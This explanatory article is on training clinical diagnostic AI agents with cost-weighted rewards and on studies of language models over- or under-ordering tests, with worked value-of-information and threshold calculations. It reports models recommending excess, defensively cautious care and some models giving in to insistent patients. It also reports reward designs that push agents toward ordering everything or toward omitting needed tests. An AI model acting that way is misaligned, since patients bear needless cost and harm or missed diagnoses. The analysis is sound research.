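# Penalising unnecessary tests in clinical AI agents: cost-weighted rewards and low-value care

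## What a diagnostic agent does and what makes a test unnecessary

A diagnostic agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that works through a patient's case in several steps, from the first complaint to a diagnosis. It questions the patient, orders tests and reads the results before committing to an answer. Doctors call the whole sequence of questions, examinations and tests a work-up. Developers can train such an agent on simulated patients by scoring each attempt with a number, called the reward, and adjusting the agent to increase it. Tests cost money and some of them hurt, so some researchers now subtract a cost penalty for unneeded tests from the reward. The penalty is meant to curb a long-familiar habit among doctors of ordering tests that do the patient no good, but an agent penalised for every test may skip the one that would have found the disease.

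A patient who feels exhausted and low may have depression, but an underactive thyroid (hypothyroidism), which makes too little of the hormones that regulate metabolism, can produce the same complaints. *MedExAgent* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to introduce a diagnostic agent trained with a cost penalty. In its illustration, language models that can only converse ask about sleep and appetite and settle on depression, while the agent orders a blood test and diagnoses hypothyroidism. The test measures thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which the pituitary gland releases to stimulate the thyroid, and free T4, a thyroid hormone. A high TSH with a low free T4 means that the thyroid is failing to respond.

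At each step the agent could ask a question, such as whether the patient feels the cold more than she used to or has put on weight. It could order the blood test straight away, which would mean a needle, a fee and a wait. Or it could give its diagnosis, which ends the work-up. If it wrongly diagnoses depression, she goes home with treatment for that while her thyroid problem goes untreated.

### A decision process with a hidden disease

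Gao and colleagues formalise this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model of an agent that must act on a situation it cannot see directly. The *state* is the patient's true disease, which the simulator draws at the start and keeps hidden. An *action* is a question, a test or a final diagnosis. After a question or a test, the agent receives an *observation*, which is the patient's reply or the test's result. The model gives the probability of each observation for each pairing of disease and action. Observations can mislead, for example when a patient describes the pain as being in the wrong place or a laboratory contaminates a sample. The *reward* arrives at the end of the case. Training changes the *policy*, the agent's rule for choosing the next action from everything it has seen so far.

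In this version the state, which is the patient's disease, never changes, whatever the agent does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real patients, especially critically ill ones, can get worse during a work-up. The model also leaves out an option that family doctors have always had, asking the patient to come back in a month. That is often sensible for tiredness, because it usually passes by itself (Stadje, Dornieden and colleagues, 2016, *The differential diagnosis of tiredness*).

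Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts the same case several times, and the group's average reward becomes the baseline. Attempts above the average get a positive "advantage" and attempts below it a negative one, as *DeepDiver* (2025), a paper on training web-search agents, explains. Training then makes the steps of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less so. Suppose the agent tries the tired patient sixteen times, earning 1 for the right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, and gets ten right. The average is 0.625, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.375 and each wrong one −0.625. The usual version, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, also divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.48, and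 gives every word of an attempt the same credit. Gao and colleagues use a related method, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), with sixteen attempts per case. It also compares attempts within the group but, in their settings, allows a larger increase in the probability of a successful step than decrease in that of a failed one.

### How far to believe a result

Two numbers describe a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who get an abnormal result, and specificity is the share of people without it who get a normal one. In the POMDP, both are probabilities of an observation given the patient's disease state and an action. The meaning of a result for a particular patient also depends on the pre-test probability, which is the chance, judged before the test, that the patient has the disease.

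*Underlying disease risk among patients with fatigue* (White, Zakkak and colleagues, 2024) followed 304,914 people who had newly reported fatigue to a general practice in England. Among the women, 2.43% were diagnosed with an underactive or overactive thyroid within twelve months, compared with 0.67% of women who had consulted without fatigue. *Screening for Thyroid Disease* (US Preventive Services Task Force, 2004) gives the TSH test a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 92%. These figures give the following results for 10,000 women with fatigue.

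| | Thyroid disease | No thyroid disease | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal TSH | 238 | 781 | 1,019 |
| Normal TSH | 5 | 8,976 | 8,981 |
| All | 243 | 9,757 | 10,000 |

Fewer than one in four of the women with an abnormal result (238 of 1,019) have thyroid disease, even though the test is a good one. Healthy women so outnumber the ill that an 8% error rate among them produces far more false positives than there are true cases. A normal result is much more conclusive, since only about one in 1,800 women who get one has the disease. This calculation is only an illustration, because the accuracy figures come from patients whom doctors had already referred to a specialist clinic. The Task Force points out that accuracy in general practice is hard to measure because doctors often use TSH itself as the reference standard.

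What a test result means depends on the pre-test probability of disease. Among women without fatigue, for whom that probability is 0.67%, an abnormal TSH would indicate disease about 8% of the time. If the patient also has dry skin, weight gain and an intolerance of cold, and these raise her probability to, say, 20%, the figure rises to 75%. Questions therefore provide some of the information that tests do, and an agent that asks them first learns more from the blood test it orders afterwards.

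The pre-test probability depends on who counts the cases and how. Stadje and colleagues pooled studies from primary care and found that doctors diagnosed depression in 18.5% of patients who came with tiredness, and that 4.3% had a serious physical disease. White and colleagues' figure for depression in women is only 3.64%, probably in large part because they counted new diagnoses and excluded anyone previously diagnosed with depression. Stadje and colleagues are firm that extensive investigation mostly produces false alarms when tiredness is the only finding. For example, if a healthy person takes ten tests, each with a specificity of 92% and independent errors, the chance of at least one abnormal result is 57%.

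### Low-value care, overuse and their relatives

*Limit, lean or listen?* (Verkerk, Tanke and colleagues, 2018) defines low-value care as care that will probably not benefit the patient, given its harms, its cost, the alternatives and the patient's preferences. Overuse is a narrower idea. *Addressing the overuse-underuse paradox in healthcare* (Hofmann, 2025) uses an older definition of it as giving care that is more likely to harm than to help. Underuse is the failure to give care that would probably have helped, and in diagnosis it covers both too little testing and the missed diagnosis that can follow. Less overuse does not automatically mean more underuse, or the reverse. Both can occur in the same visit, as when a doctor orders a brain scan and a vitamin panel for a tired woman but no thyroid test (TSH).

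Overdiagnosis occurs when a doctor correctly diagnoses a disease in someone without symptoms, but the disease would never have caused symptoms or an early death. It differs from a false positive, which is a wrong result in someone who does not have the disease. Thyroid screening can lead to overdiagnosis because many people who feel well have subclinical hypothyroidism, a raised TSH with a normal free T4. The Task Force estimated that screening 1,000 women might prevent three cases of overt hypothyroidism in five years, if early treatment works as hoped, while 40 of them would take tablets for those five years without clear benefit.

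A cascade is the chain of further tests and treatments that an unneeded test or an incidental finding sets off. Testing the tired patient could easily start one. *Combination Thyroid Hormone Replacement* reports that close to 10% of women over 60 have subclinical hypothyroidism, so testing tired or depressed women of that age will often find it by coincidence. A second TSH test follows, then perhaps an antibody test, and then tablets of levothyroxine, the usual hormone. *Thyroid testing in primary hypothyroidism* (Ambasta, Grenet and colleagues, 2025) reports that the antibody test seldom changes treatment. According to the Task Force, about one in four people who take levothyroxine is on an unintentionally high dose. Cascades can also start, according to Hofmann, when a doctor orders tests without examining the patient properly. The pre-test probability is then low, so the results are hard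 to trust, and the doctor orders more tests to clarify them.

These definitions differ on whether price matters. The definition of overuse that Hofmann adopts compares harm with benefit and leaves out price. Hofmann also quotes a broader definition of low-value care, which includes care whose added cost brings no proportional added benefit. A harmless scan that helps very slightly and costs a thousand dollars is not overuse, but it may well be low-value care on the broader definition. Bock, Vaassen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding healthcare efficiency*, reviewed 26 articles on such terms and found that the articles differ over whose value counts. In cost-effectiveness analysis, value depends on what a sum of money could do for a whole population, whereas "value-based" care starts from the outcomes that matter to the individual patient. The phrase "low-value care" is used in both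 senses.

Verkerk and colleagues accept both viewpoints and sort low-value care by the reason for it. An MRI scan of a patient with a slipped disc can be of low value because nothing in her condition called for it, because another hospital had already done one, or because she would refuse surgery whatever it showed. In the second case, the scan mainly wastes the payer's money. In the third, it is of low value because of her own preferences, which nobody can know without asking her. Anyone who designs a cost penalty decides which of these reasons to count, knowingly or not. A penalty for discomfort measures harm to the patient, and a penalty for money spent usually measures the burden on an insurer or the public, but neither includes what the patient wants.

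### A normal result does not make a test unnecessary

Verkerk and colleagues limit their typology to care that a physician could have recognised as low-value when deciding on it, and exclude care that only proved useless afterwards. This distinction matters a great deal for tests, because most of what a doctor learns in hindsight is whether the result was normal.

*Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit*, a review, reports that some authors call a laboratory test inappropriate if it has no meaningful effect on treatment or comes back normal. The review's counterexample is troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. In a patient with a suspected heart attack, a normal troponin is an important finding. A normal TSH is also informative in the tired patient. Ambasta and colleagues cite a primary care guideline that lists tiredness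 and low mood among the symptoms that warrant the test, and in the example above a normal result lowers her chance of thyroid disease from 2.4% to about 0.05%. The doctor can then attend to the depression, usually without repeating the test.

Doctors often order tests to rule out diagnoses. In *Perception of usefulness of laboratory tests ordering by internal medicine residents*, a study of trainees at one university hospital's outpatient clinic, the most common use was to exclude other diagnoses, at 26.7% of tests. The trainees saw no use in 17.3%. *Excessive diagnostic testing in acute kidney injury* first measured the yield of abnormal results only, then reviewed 100 patients' records for normal results that had affected diagnosis or treatment, for instance by letting doctors postpone a biopsy.

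The reverse mistake is to treat a test as justified because its result was abnormal. Ambasta and colleagues advise against routine thyroid testing in adults without symptoms. If such a test finds a raised TSH, ordering it was still a poor decision given what was known at the time.

A fairer way to judge a test is to look at the reason for ordering it. *Clinical decision support improves the appropriateness of laboratory test ordering* reports the Belgian ELMO trial, which did this using clinical guidelines. The trial's score is the number of appropriate tests divided by the sum of appropriate tests, inappropriate tests and, for four conditions including thyroid disease, recommended tests that the doctor failed to order. A doctor with six appropriate tests, two inappropriate ones and two omissions scores 6 out of 10. Dropping the two inappropriate tests raises the score to 6 out of 8, but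 dropping appropriate ones as well lowers it again. This method requires somebody to first write down which tests each indication calls for.

Normal results are still useful for comparing large groups. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* treats a high rate of testing with a low yield of diagnoses as a sign of probable overuse in a group of patients, and warns that a low rate of testing may go with more missed diagnoses. This approach is reasonable for a hospital, but it cannot determine whether an individual patient needed a particular blood test.

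### Why a reward for the right diagnosis is not enough

Ten of the sixteen attempts at the tired patient reached the right diagnosis. One of those ten might have asked three questions and ordered a TSH, while another ordered the TSH, a brain scan, a lumbar puncture and forty other blood tests. If the reward depends only on the diagnosis, both earn 1 and get the same advantage. Every step of an attempt shares its credit, so training makes the lumbar puncture more probable along with the TSH. If all sixteen attempts get the diagnosis right, the average reward is 1, every advantage is zero, and training does nothing to favour the attempts with fewer tests.

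A reward without a cost penalty will probably come to favour more testing. Tests cause a simulated patient no pain and leave no bill, and an extra result will occasionally catch a diagnosis that the agent would otherwise have missed, so ordering every test is the safe policy. Gao and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in a version of their agent trained without the cost penalty, which ordered many more examinations per case.

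## How often AI systems recommend unnecessary tests

Language models not trained to save money recommend more care than doctors do, at least when asked for a complete plan of care. The most direct measurement comes from an October 2026 study in *NEJM AI*. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), the AI plans would have cost $314 per visit on average, against $97 for the plans of the doctors who treated the same patients. Yet in an *Annals of Internal Medicine* study published the same month, six models recommended unneeded care in only 5.4% of the cases where the right answer was to do nothing.

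### Plans for 200 ordinary visits

Aran's team took 200 de-identified notes from US outpatient and emergency visits. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that the notes came from MTSamples, a public collection. Each AI system wrote its own plan from the patient's presenting information. Separate language models then extracted the orders from that plan and the physician's. The researchers priced every test and referral at the 2026 rates of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people.

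The team tested 24 systems. Twenty were general-purpose models, and the $314 average is for those twenty, according to *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи. В чём подвох?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site Hi-News.ru. The systems built specifically for medicine were no more restrained. Among the general-purpose models, the lowest average was $209 per visit, more than twice the physicians' figure, and the highest was $599.

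| Average cost per visit | Physicians | 20 general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | $71 | $176 |
| Referrals to specialists (total less tests) | $26 | $138 |
| Total | $97 | $314 |

Extra tests account for $105 of the gap, and extra referrals account for almost all the rest. These figures are estimates of what the recommended care would cost. They exclude drug prices, although the AI systems recommended nearly twice as many new medications as the doctors did.

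Most of the added testing was for patients the doctor had not tested at all. The physicians ordered no diagnostic test in 133 of the 200 visits (66.5%). TechTarget reports that the AI systems added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, or about 60 to 105 patients, depending on the system. The physicians' average of $71 therefore comes from only a third of the visits, at roughly $212 each, whereas the AI systems probably ordered at least one test for most patients.

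The most common additions were routine screening tests: a complete blood count, a comprehensive metabolic panel, a lipid panel, haemoglobin A1c (which reflects blood sugar over the past few months) and thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). TSH is a sensible test for a tired patient, but ordering it routinely will produce many false positives, some of which will lead to a cascade of follow-up care.

Some of the extra orders were justified. In nearly a fifth of the AI plans, the researchers found orders that clinical guidelines support but the physician had left out. Because the study compares each plan with what one doctor did, these orders add to the AI system's excess cost even though they correct underuse. It is unclear how much of the $217 gap they explain, since their share of the cost may differ from the share of plans that include them. The doctor could also rule out some possibilities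 by looking at the patient, whereas the model had only the note, and limited information is some reason to ask for more data.

The researchers write that the AI recommendations resemble defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from being sued. Fear of lawsuits cannot explain this pattern in a language model, so if the comparison holds, the pattern presumably comes from what doctors write. Healio's *Overly cautious ChatGPT inaccurate at prescribing correct treatment* (2024) covered a study in which ChatGPT was more likely than emergency physicians to recommend unnecessary X-rays and antibiotics. Models have improved greatly since then, but most still recommend too much care when they write a plan.

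### One test at a time

Dean Ariel, a family doctor at the Israeli health organisation Clalit, and Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University led the *Annals* study. They based it on Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies list tests and treatments that doctors should usually avoid. They built 225 clinical scenarios from 15 of its recommendations (בליזובסקי, 2026, *מודלי שפה ממליצים רק לעתים רחוקות על בדיקות מיותרות*, in the Israeli science magazine *Hayadan*). In some scenarios the patient needed no intervention, and in parallel versions the researchers added details that justified the test or treatment. A pair might describe the same back pain twice, once by itself and once with signs of nerve damage that call for a scan.

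*AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that six models did not recommend a test or treatment in 94.6% of cases where the patient didn't need it, and wrongly advised against it in 0.6% of cases where the patient did. The 94.6% is meaningful because each scenario where nothing was needed was paired with one where the test or treatment was needed. A model that rejected every request would score perfectly on the first group but fail every scenario in the second.

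The errors clustered in areas where medical guidance is disputed. The models recommended an unnecessary electrocardiogram in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients, and an unnecessary thyroid ultrasound in 42.8% of cases with a small nodule found by chance. If each of the 15 recommendations had the same number of scenarios, these two would account for nearly nine in ten of the unnecessary tests recommended, and the average rate for the other thirteen would be below 1%. Laban warned that the models' rates of recommending unnecessary tests on identical cases ranged from below 10% to 80%, so the advice a patient gets in a disputed area may depend mostly on which chatbot she uses.

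Ariel's explanation is that the models learned medicine from the human literature and picked up the hesitations in it along with the knowledge. That fits the clustering well, but it fits less well with the metabolic panels that Aran's team found in so many plans, because few doctors would defend those on principle.

The *Annals* study did not test what happens when a patient insists. Ariel gives the example of someone who has had stomach pain for two weeks and wants a colonoscopy with no medical reason for it. The examination is invasive, requires sedation and can injure the bowel. Ariel told גואטה (2026), in *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, that models have become much better at resisting pressure when they recognise a possible danger, but that a patient can eventually persuade them. The low error rate may therefore not hold in a long conversation with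 a worried person.

Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) asked language models direct questions about preventive care and compared the answers with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force. Agreement varied but was markedly better in newer models. The models departed from the recommendations mainly by avoiding definite statements. This is a minor fault in conversation, but a model that does not clearly rule out a test may include it when drawing up a plan of care.

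### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the difference comes from how many chances a model has to make a mistake. Each scenario in the *Annals* study covers one test or treatment, while a model that writes a whole plan can include any test it thinks of. A model can therefore be right about nearly every test and still order something unnecessary for more than half its patients. For example, suppose a model rejects an unneeded test 94.6% of the time, and 15 such tests are conceivable for each patient. If its errors are independent, 57% of its plans will include at least one of them. That is within the 45% to 79% that Aran's team observed, though the match is partly luck, since real errors are not independent and the two studies did not cover the same tests.

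The form of the question probably matters too. Asking whether a patient needs a thyroid ultrasound suggests that she might not, and a model can then draw on published advice about when the test is needed. When a model drafts a plan, nobody asks it whether a test such as the lipid panel is necessary. The model also has to complete the plan in a single answer, while a family doctor can wait for the next visit.

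The two teams also judged the models against different standards, Aran's against what one doctor did and Ariel's against what medical societies recommend. If a model orders a test that guidelines support but the doctor forgot, the test counts against it in the first comparison and in its favour in the second. The societies' lists cover only situations clear enough for a committee to agree on, so they leave out a great deal of everyday testing, such as a blood count for someone with a lingering cough. A doctor's plan can be used for comparison in these cases because every visit has one, though the plan may be flawed.

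The *NEJM AI* result is more relevant to a diagnostic agent, because an agent has to think of the tests itself. The *Annals* result suggests that the agent's over-testing might be correctable, because the model already contains much of the knowledge about which tests are useless but fails to apply it when it plans.

### Harm from tests left out

Cost and agreement with guidelines are poor measures of how badly a patient may be harmed. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures this directly, using 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at an academic medical centre. Twenty-nine physicians judged whether the benefit of each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture or starting an antibiotic, outweighed its harm. They also rated how severe the harm would be if a doctor took an inappropriate action (an error of commission)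 or left out an appropriate one (an error of omission). The researchers then scored the recommendations of 31 models that were widely used at the time.

Omissions made up 50.2% of all harmful errors and 76.6% of the severe ones. Some of that imbalance comes from the cases themselves, because a program that picked actions at random would make 63.9% of its severe errors by omission. Omissions include missing medicines, advice and follow-up as well as missing tests. Even so, much of the best models' lead came from leaving out fewer necessary diagnostic steps.

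The researchers included an imaginary model that only offers reassurance. Never ordering anything is the cheapest policy, but it was also the most dangerous for these patients. The imaginary model would cause at least one severe error in about 29 of the 100 cases, compared with about 22 for the worst real model and about nine for the best.

These patients were not typical, however. Each had a doctor who was puzzled enough to write to a specialist, so they usually needed some action. In the *NEJM AI* sample, the physicians saw no need for a test in two thirds of the visits. A model that never recommended tests would do far less harm there, and omissions would probably account for a smaller share of the harm.

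Wu and colleagues also examined how caution about ordering relates to safety, using three scores:

- *Completeness* is the share of cases in which a model recommends every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm.
- *Restraint* is the number of appropriate actions a model recommends, divided by the appropriate and the uncertain ones together. A plan with six appropriate actions and four uncertain ones scores 60%. Clearly inappropriate actions do not enter into it, so the score measures how far a model avoids care of doubtful value.
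- *Safety* combines mild, moderate and severe errors of both kinds, weighted by severity.

OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest restraint of any model, at 69.3%, and the lowest completeness, at 28.2%. In more than two thirds of cases, it left out at least one action that the patient needed. Across 176 single models and combinations of models, restraint and completeness had a correlation of −0.69. Safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint and fell on either side. The average number of actions per case ranged from 5.1 to 14.4 across the models and had no significant correlation with the number of harmful errors.

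This curve compares different systems and does not track a single system as it becomes more restrained. A cost penalty could plausibly move a model along the curve, in which case a small penalty would make an over-ordering model safer and a large one would make it more dangerous. However, a model may score high on restraint either because it judges well or because it says little.

NOHARM seems to contradict the *NEJM AI* study in one respect. Ten internal medicine physicians worked through 30 of the NOHARM cases, and their restraint did not differ from the models'. The average model was also more complete than the physicians, by 15.6 percentage points. The most likely explanation is again the choice of patients. When a case calls for some action, models and doctors add doubtful extra recommendations at similar rates. Models do worse than doctors in the many visits where a doctor would do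 nothing, and NOHARM contains few of those.

### Ordering tests in sequence

The studies described so far collect a model's recommendations in a single answer, whereas a diagnostic agent receives each result before it chooses the next test. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, studied such an agent by connecting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to Body Interact, a commercial virtual-patient simulator that medical schools use for training. The agent handled four cases: low blood sugar at home, and pneumonia, a stroke and heart failure in an emergency room. Like Gao and colleagues, they describe the task as a POMDP, but here the patient's condition changes over time and results take time to arrive. A needless test can then do harm by causing delay, for example if someone with bleeding that presses on the brain has to wait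 half an hour for an ultrasound of the heart.

The researchers compared the agent with more than 14,000 runs by medical students and with an experienced emergency physician. It completed the cases at least as often as the students, matched or beat them on time and diagnostic accuracy, and closely followed most of the physician's actions. It ordered the most informative tests first, and its estimate of the diagnosis changed less and less as results came in. Its stated confidence was close to how often it was right. This is roughly how an agent would behave if it weighed the value of information, which is how much learning a result before deciding is expected to improve the decision.

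Such an agent has much of what it needs to know when to stop testing, but it may still not stop, since it can order the best test first and then order ten more. Meincke and colleagues treat test spending, time and the quality of communication as separate outcomes and don't weight them against each other, so their framework does not define how much testing is too much. The agent also talked to its patients less than either the students or the physician did, which is a drawback because patients' answers help in interpreting the tests.

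In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to check how language model assistance affected care in working clinics. The assistance removed some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but it added negative tests for urinary tract infection and anaemia. The detection rate for these conditions did not rise significantly, which suggests some overuse. Reviewers preferred the assisted plans, but the on-site physicians saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment, so reviews of written plans can overrate those that include more.

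### What a thrifty prompt can do

The simplest remedy for over-ordering is to ask the model to stop. Aran's team tried prompts that told the systems to be conscious of cost, or to be extremely unwilling to spend money. Both lowered the cost of the plans, but neither brought it down to the physicians' level. With the most frugal prompt, the recommended care still cost 1.4 times as much as the physicians' plans, Hi-News.ru reports.

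A ratio of 1.4 is a bigger improvement than it sounds. It means about $136 per visit, down from $314, so the prompt removed roughly four fifths of the excess over the physicians' figure. If cutting costs were the only aim, a developer could write a stricter prompt and perhaps get below that figure.

But total cost does not show which tests the model dropped. Nearly a fifth of the original plans contained justified orders that the doctor had missed, and a model instructed to save money might cut those along with the lipid panels. The instruction is the same for every patient, whether she has a cold or an early cancer, and the model gets no feedback on whether it chose well. NOHARM suggests that telling a model to do less is risky, since restraint beyond a moderate level was associated with worse safety. To judge a cost-saving prompt, researchers would need to count the necessary tests it suppresses,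 as Ariel's team did with its paired scenarios.

Prompts can work better when they contain a more specific instruction than to be economical. In some of their experiments, Wu and colleagues had a second and third model review the first one's recommendations, with instructions to reduce harm. The best three-model teams scored 8 percentage points higher on safety than the best single models. Teams that mixed models from different companies tended to improve on both completeness and restraint, so improving one does not always worsen the other. Using several models requires more computation per case.

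A prompt also leaves the balance between cost and care to whoever writes it. *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) quotes Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, on the dangers of favouring either one. Wachter warns that a machine set to optimise care for every individual would put society "on a path toward bankruptcy", and that one set to cost-effectiveness would soon revive public talk of "death panels". Wachter would have the tools offer several recommendations and explain the trade-offs of each. That may work well when a clinician reads the output, but it is harder to apply to an agent that orders a dozen tests in sequence, because the agent has to settle the trade-off at every step.

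Training is attractive mainly because it can correct the agent case by case, which a prompt cannot do. A developer who knows the diagnosis in each training case can reward the agent for skipping a test that would have added nothing and penalise it for skipping one it needed. The argument for training is indirect, because none of these studies trained a model to order fewer tests. They do indicate that models can usually recognise a useless test when asked about it, so training would have to make them apply that judgement unprompted, without also teaching them to omit tests that matter.

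## When a test is worth its price

According to decision theory, a test is worth ordering only if its value of information, meaning how much its result is expected to improve the decision, exceeds its price. Developers can use a cost penalty to try to teach an agent this rule by trial and error, so that it drops useless tests and keeps the others.

As a formula, the value of information is:

VOI = Σ P(r) × max EU(d | r) − max EU(d)

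Here d is a decision, such as a diagnosis or a treatment, and EU(d) is its expected utility, or how good the outcome would be on average over the diseases the patient may have. The last term, max EU(d), is the best the doctor can do without the test. The letter r stands for a possible test result and P(r) for its probability. After each result, the doctor would choose the decision that is then best, which has an expected utility of max EU(d | r). The sum Σ adds these values over all the results, each multiplied by its probability.

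Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, subtract a test's cost and any harm it does to the patient from its benefit, and call the result the incremental net benefit. If several tests have a positive net benefit, the doctor should choose the one with the highest. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, apply the same rule to questions. They use simulated clinics simple enough for them to compute the exact optimal policy. They penalise the agent 0.03 for each question, so a question is worth asking only if it is expected to improve the decision by more than 0.03.

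When a doctor knows all the probabilities, the value of information is never negative, because the doctor can always ignore a result. Manski (2026) derives this from Jensen's inequality in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*. The value is often zero, though. If the same decision is best whatever the result, the test adds nothing, and any cost makes it a net loss, as *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) points out.

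### Two diseases and one test

Suppose a patient has either disease A or disease B, and a test identifies each correctly 90% of the time. A correct diagnosis is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The doctor estimates an 80% probability of A from the history and examination.

Without the test, the doctor should diagnose A and will be right 80% of the time. The test has a 74% chance of returning A, which makes A 97% likely, and a 26% chance of returning B, which makes B 69% likely. The doctor should accept either result and will then be right 90% of the time. The test raises the expected score from 0.80 to 0.90, so it is worth any price up to 0.10.

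If A is 95% likely before the test, the same test is worth nothing. A result of B raises the probability of B from 5% to 32%, which still leaves A twice as likely, so the doctor will diagnose A whatever the result and be right 95% of the time. Always accepting the result would lower that to 90%.

At 95%, the test still provides information, but none that is useful for this decision. This matters because some systems choose tests by how much they are expected to shift the probabilities. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) describes one such system, ACTMED, which in a worked example selects a creatinine test over a sodium test because its expected shift is larger. By ACTMED's measure, the test for A and B is about a third as informative at 95% as at 80%, so the measure does not reveal that the test is useless for this decision. ACTMED leaves the clinician to judge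 whether the shift is likely to affect treatment.

So far both mistakes have been equally bad. Now suppose that missing B carries a loss of 10 and missing A a loss of 1, perhaps because B is a cancer and A a passing infection. At 95% probability of A, a doctor without a test should still diagnose A, because the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.50, compared with 0.95 for diagnosing B. But a test result of B raises the chance of B to 32%, which is now high enough that the doctor should diagnose B.

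Of 1,000 such patients, 50 have B. The test detects 45 of them and misses 5, for a loss of 50. It also leads the doctor to diagnose B in 95 of the 950 patients who have A, which adds a loss of 95. The total loss is 145, or 0.145 per patient, compared with 0.50 without the test. The test, previously worthless, is now worth up to 0.355 per patient.

Accuracy has meanwhile fallen from 95% to 90%. A developer who scored the agent only on accuracy would conclude that the test did harm, although it prevented most of the serious misses. The right limit on a test's price depends on the harm of a miss, which accuracy doesn't measure. Manski similarly criticises the use of conventional statistics in medical research for considering the probability of an error but not the size of the resulting loss.

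### The two thresholds

Pauker and Kassirer gave this reasoning its standard clinical form in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1980). They considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat straight away, or test first and treat according to the result. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above a higher test-treatment threshold. The test is worth doing only between the two. Doctors who skip the scan when a lung clot is unlikely enough are using a threshold of this kind.

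Both thresholds come from comparing expected losses. In the example, let p be the probability of B and T the price of the test, and keep the costs of 10 for missing B and 1 for missing A. The doctor has three options:

- Diagnosing A without a test loses 10p.
- Diagnosing B without a test loses 1 − p.
- Testing and accepting the result loses 0.1 × 10p for the cases of B it misses, 0.1 × (1 − p) for the cases of A it mislabels, and T for the test. That comes to 0.9p + 0.1 + T.

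At the testing threshold, the doctor is indifferent between testing and diagnosing A without a test, so 10p = 0.9p + 0.1 + T, which gives p = (0.1 + T) / 9.1. At the test-treatment threshold, the doctor is indifferent between testing and diagnosing B without a test, so 1 − p = 0.9p + 0.1 + T, which gives p = (0.9 − T) / 1.9. A higher price raises the lower threshold and lowers the upper one, so testing makes sense over a narrower range of p. A risk of injury from the test has the same effect because it is also part of T.

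For any disease and any yes-or-no test, let m be the loss from failing to treat someone who has the disease and f the loss from treating someone who does not. The thresholds are then:

Testing threshold = [(1 − specificity) × f + T] / [(1 − specificity) × f + sensitivity × m]

Test-treatment threshold = [specificity × f − T] / [specificity × f + (1 − sensitivity) × m]

The table applies these formulas to the test for A and B, first with a penalty of 1 for either mistake and then with the penalty for missing B raised to 10.

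| Price of the test | Range of p for testing, mistakes equally bad | Range of p for testing, missing B ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% to 90% | 1.1% to 47% |
| 0.10 | 20% to 80% | 2.2% to 42% |
| 0.20 | 30% to 70% | 3.3% to 37% |
| 0.40 | 50% only | 5.5% to 26% |

The patient with a 5% chance of B is outside the range in the middle column even when the test is free, but inside the range in the right-hand column until the price reaches 0.355. Making a miss more serious lowers both ends of the range, so a patient with a 60% chance of B should now be treated for it without a test.

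Guidelines sometimes use the middle column implicitly. In 2013 the European Society of Cardiology advised doctors not to test for stable coronary artery disease when its probability was below 15%, to use non-invasive tests between 15% and 85%, and to diagnose it without them above 85%. The society reasoned that these tests are about 85% accurate, so outside that range a doctor would make fewer mistakes by not testing. Böttcher and Felder object that this reasoning ignores the cost and harm of the tests and assumes that missing the disease is exactly as bad as treating someone who doesn't have it.

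Clinicians shift their testing thresholds when missing a disease would be more dangerous. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) review a study that asked clinicians whether they would test, treat or do neither for hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The researchers used the answers and the accuracy of a rapid genetic test to calculate the range of tuberculosis probabilities in which testing was worthwhile. The range was 8.2% to 97% for a stable hospital patient and 0.08% to 23% for an unstable one, so the test became worth doing at about a hundredth of the probability.

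The formulas can also make testing look less useful than it is. They assume that a test has one fixed sensitivity and specificity, but many tests give a graded result, and the doctor can choose the cut-off. A TSH far above the normal range is much stronger evidence of thyroid failure than one just above it. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that the best cut-off depends on the pre-test probability, and that fixing it in advance makes the testing range too narrow. In the two-disease example, a 90% accurate test is useless at a pre-test probability of 95% only if it reports just A or B. If an extreme reading occurred almost exclusively in B, it could change the diagnosis, and the test would have some value.

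### Tests that are useful only together

The formula gives the value of one test at a time, assuming the doctor decides as soon as the result arrives. An agent can order another test instead, which changes the first test's value.

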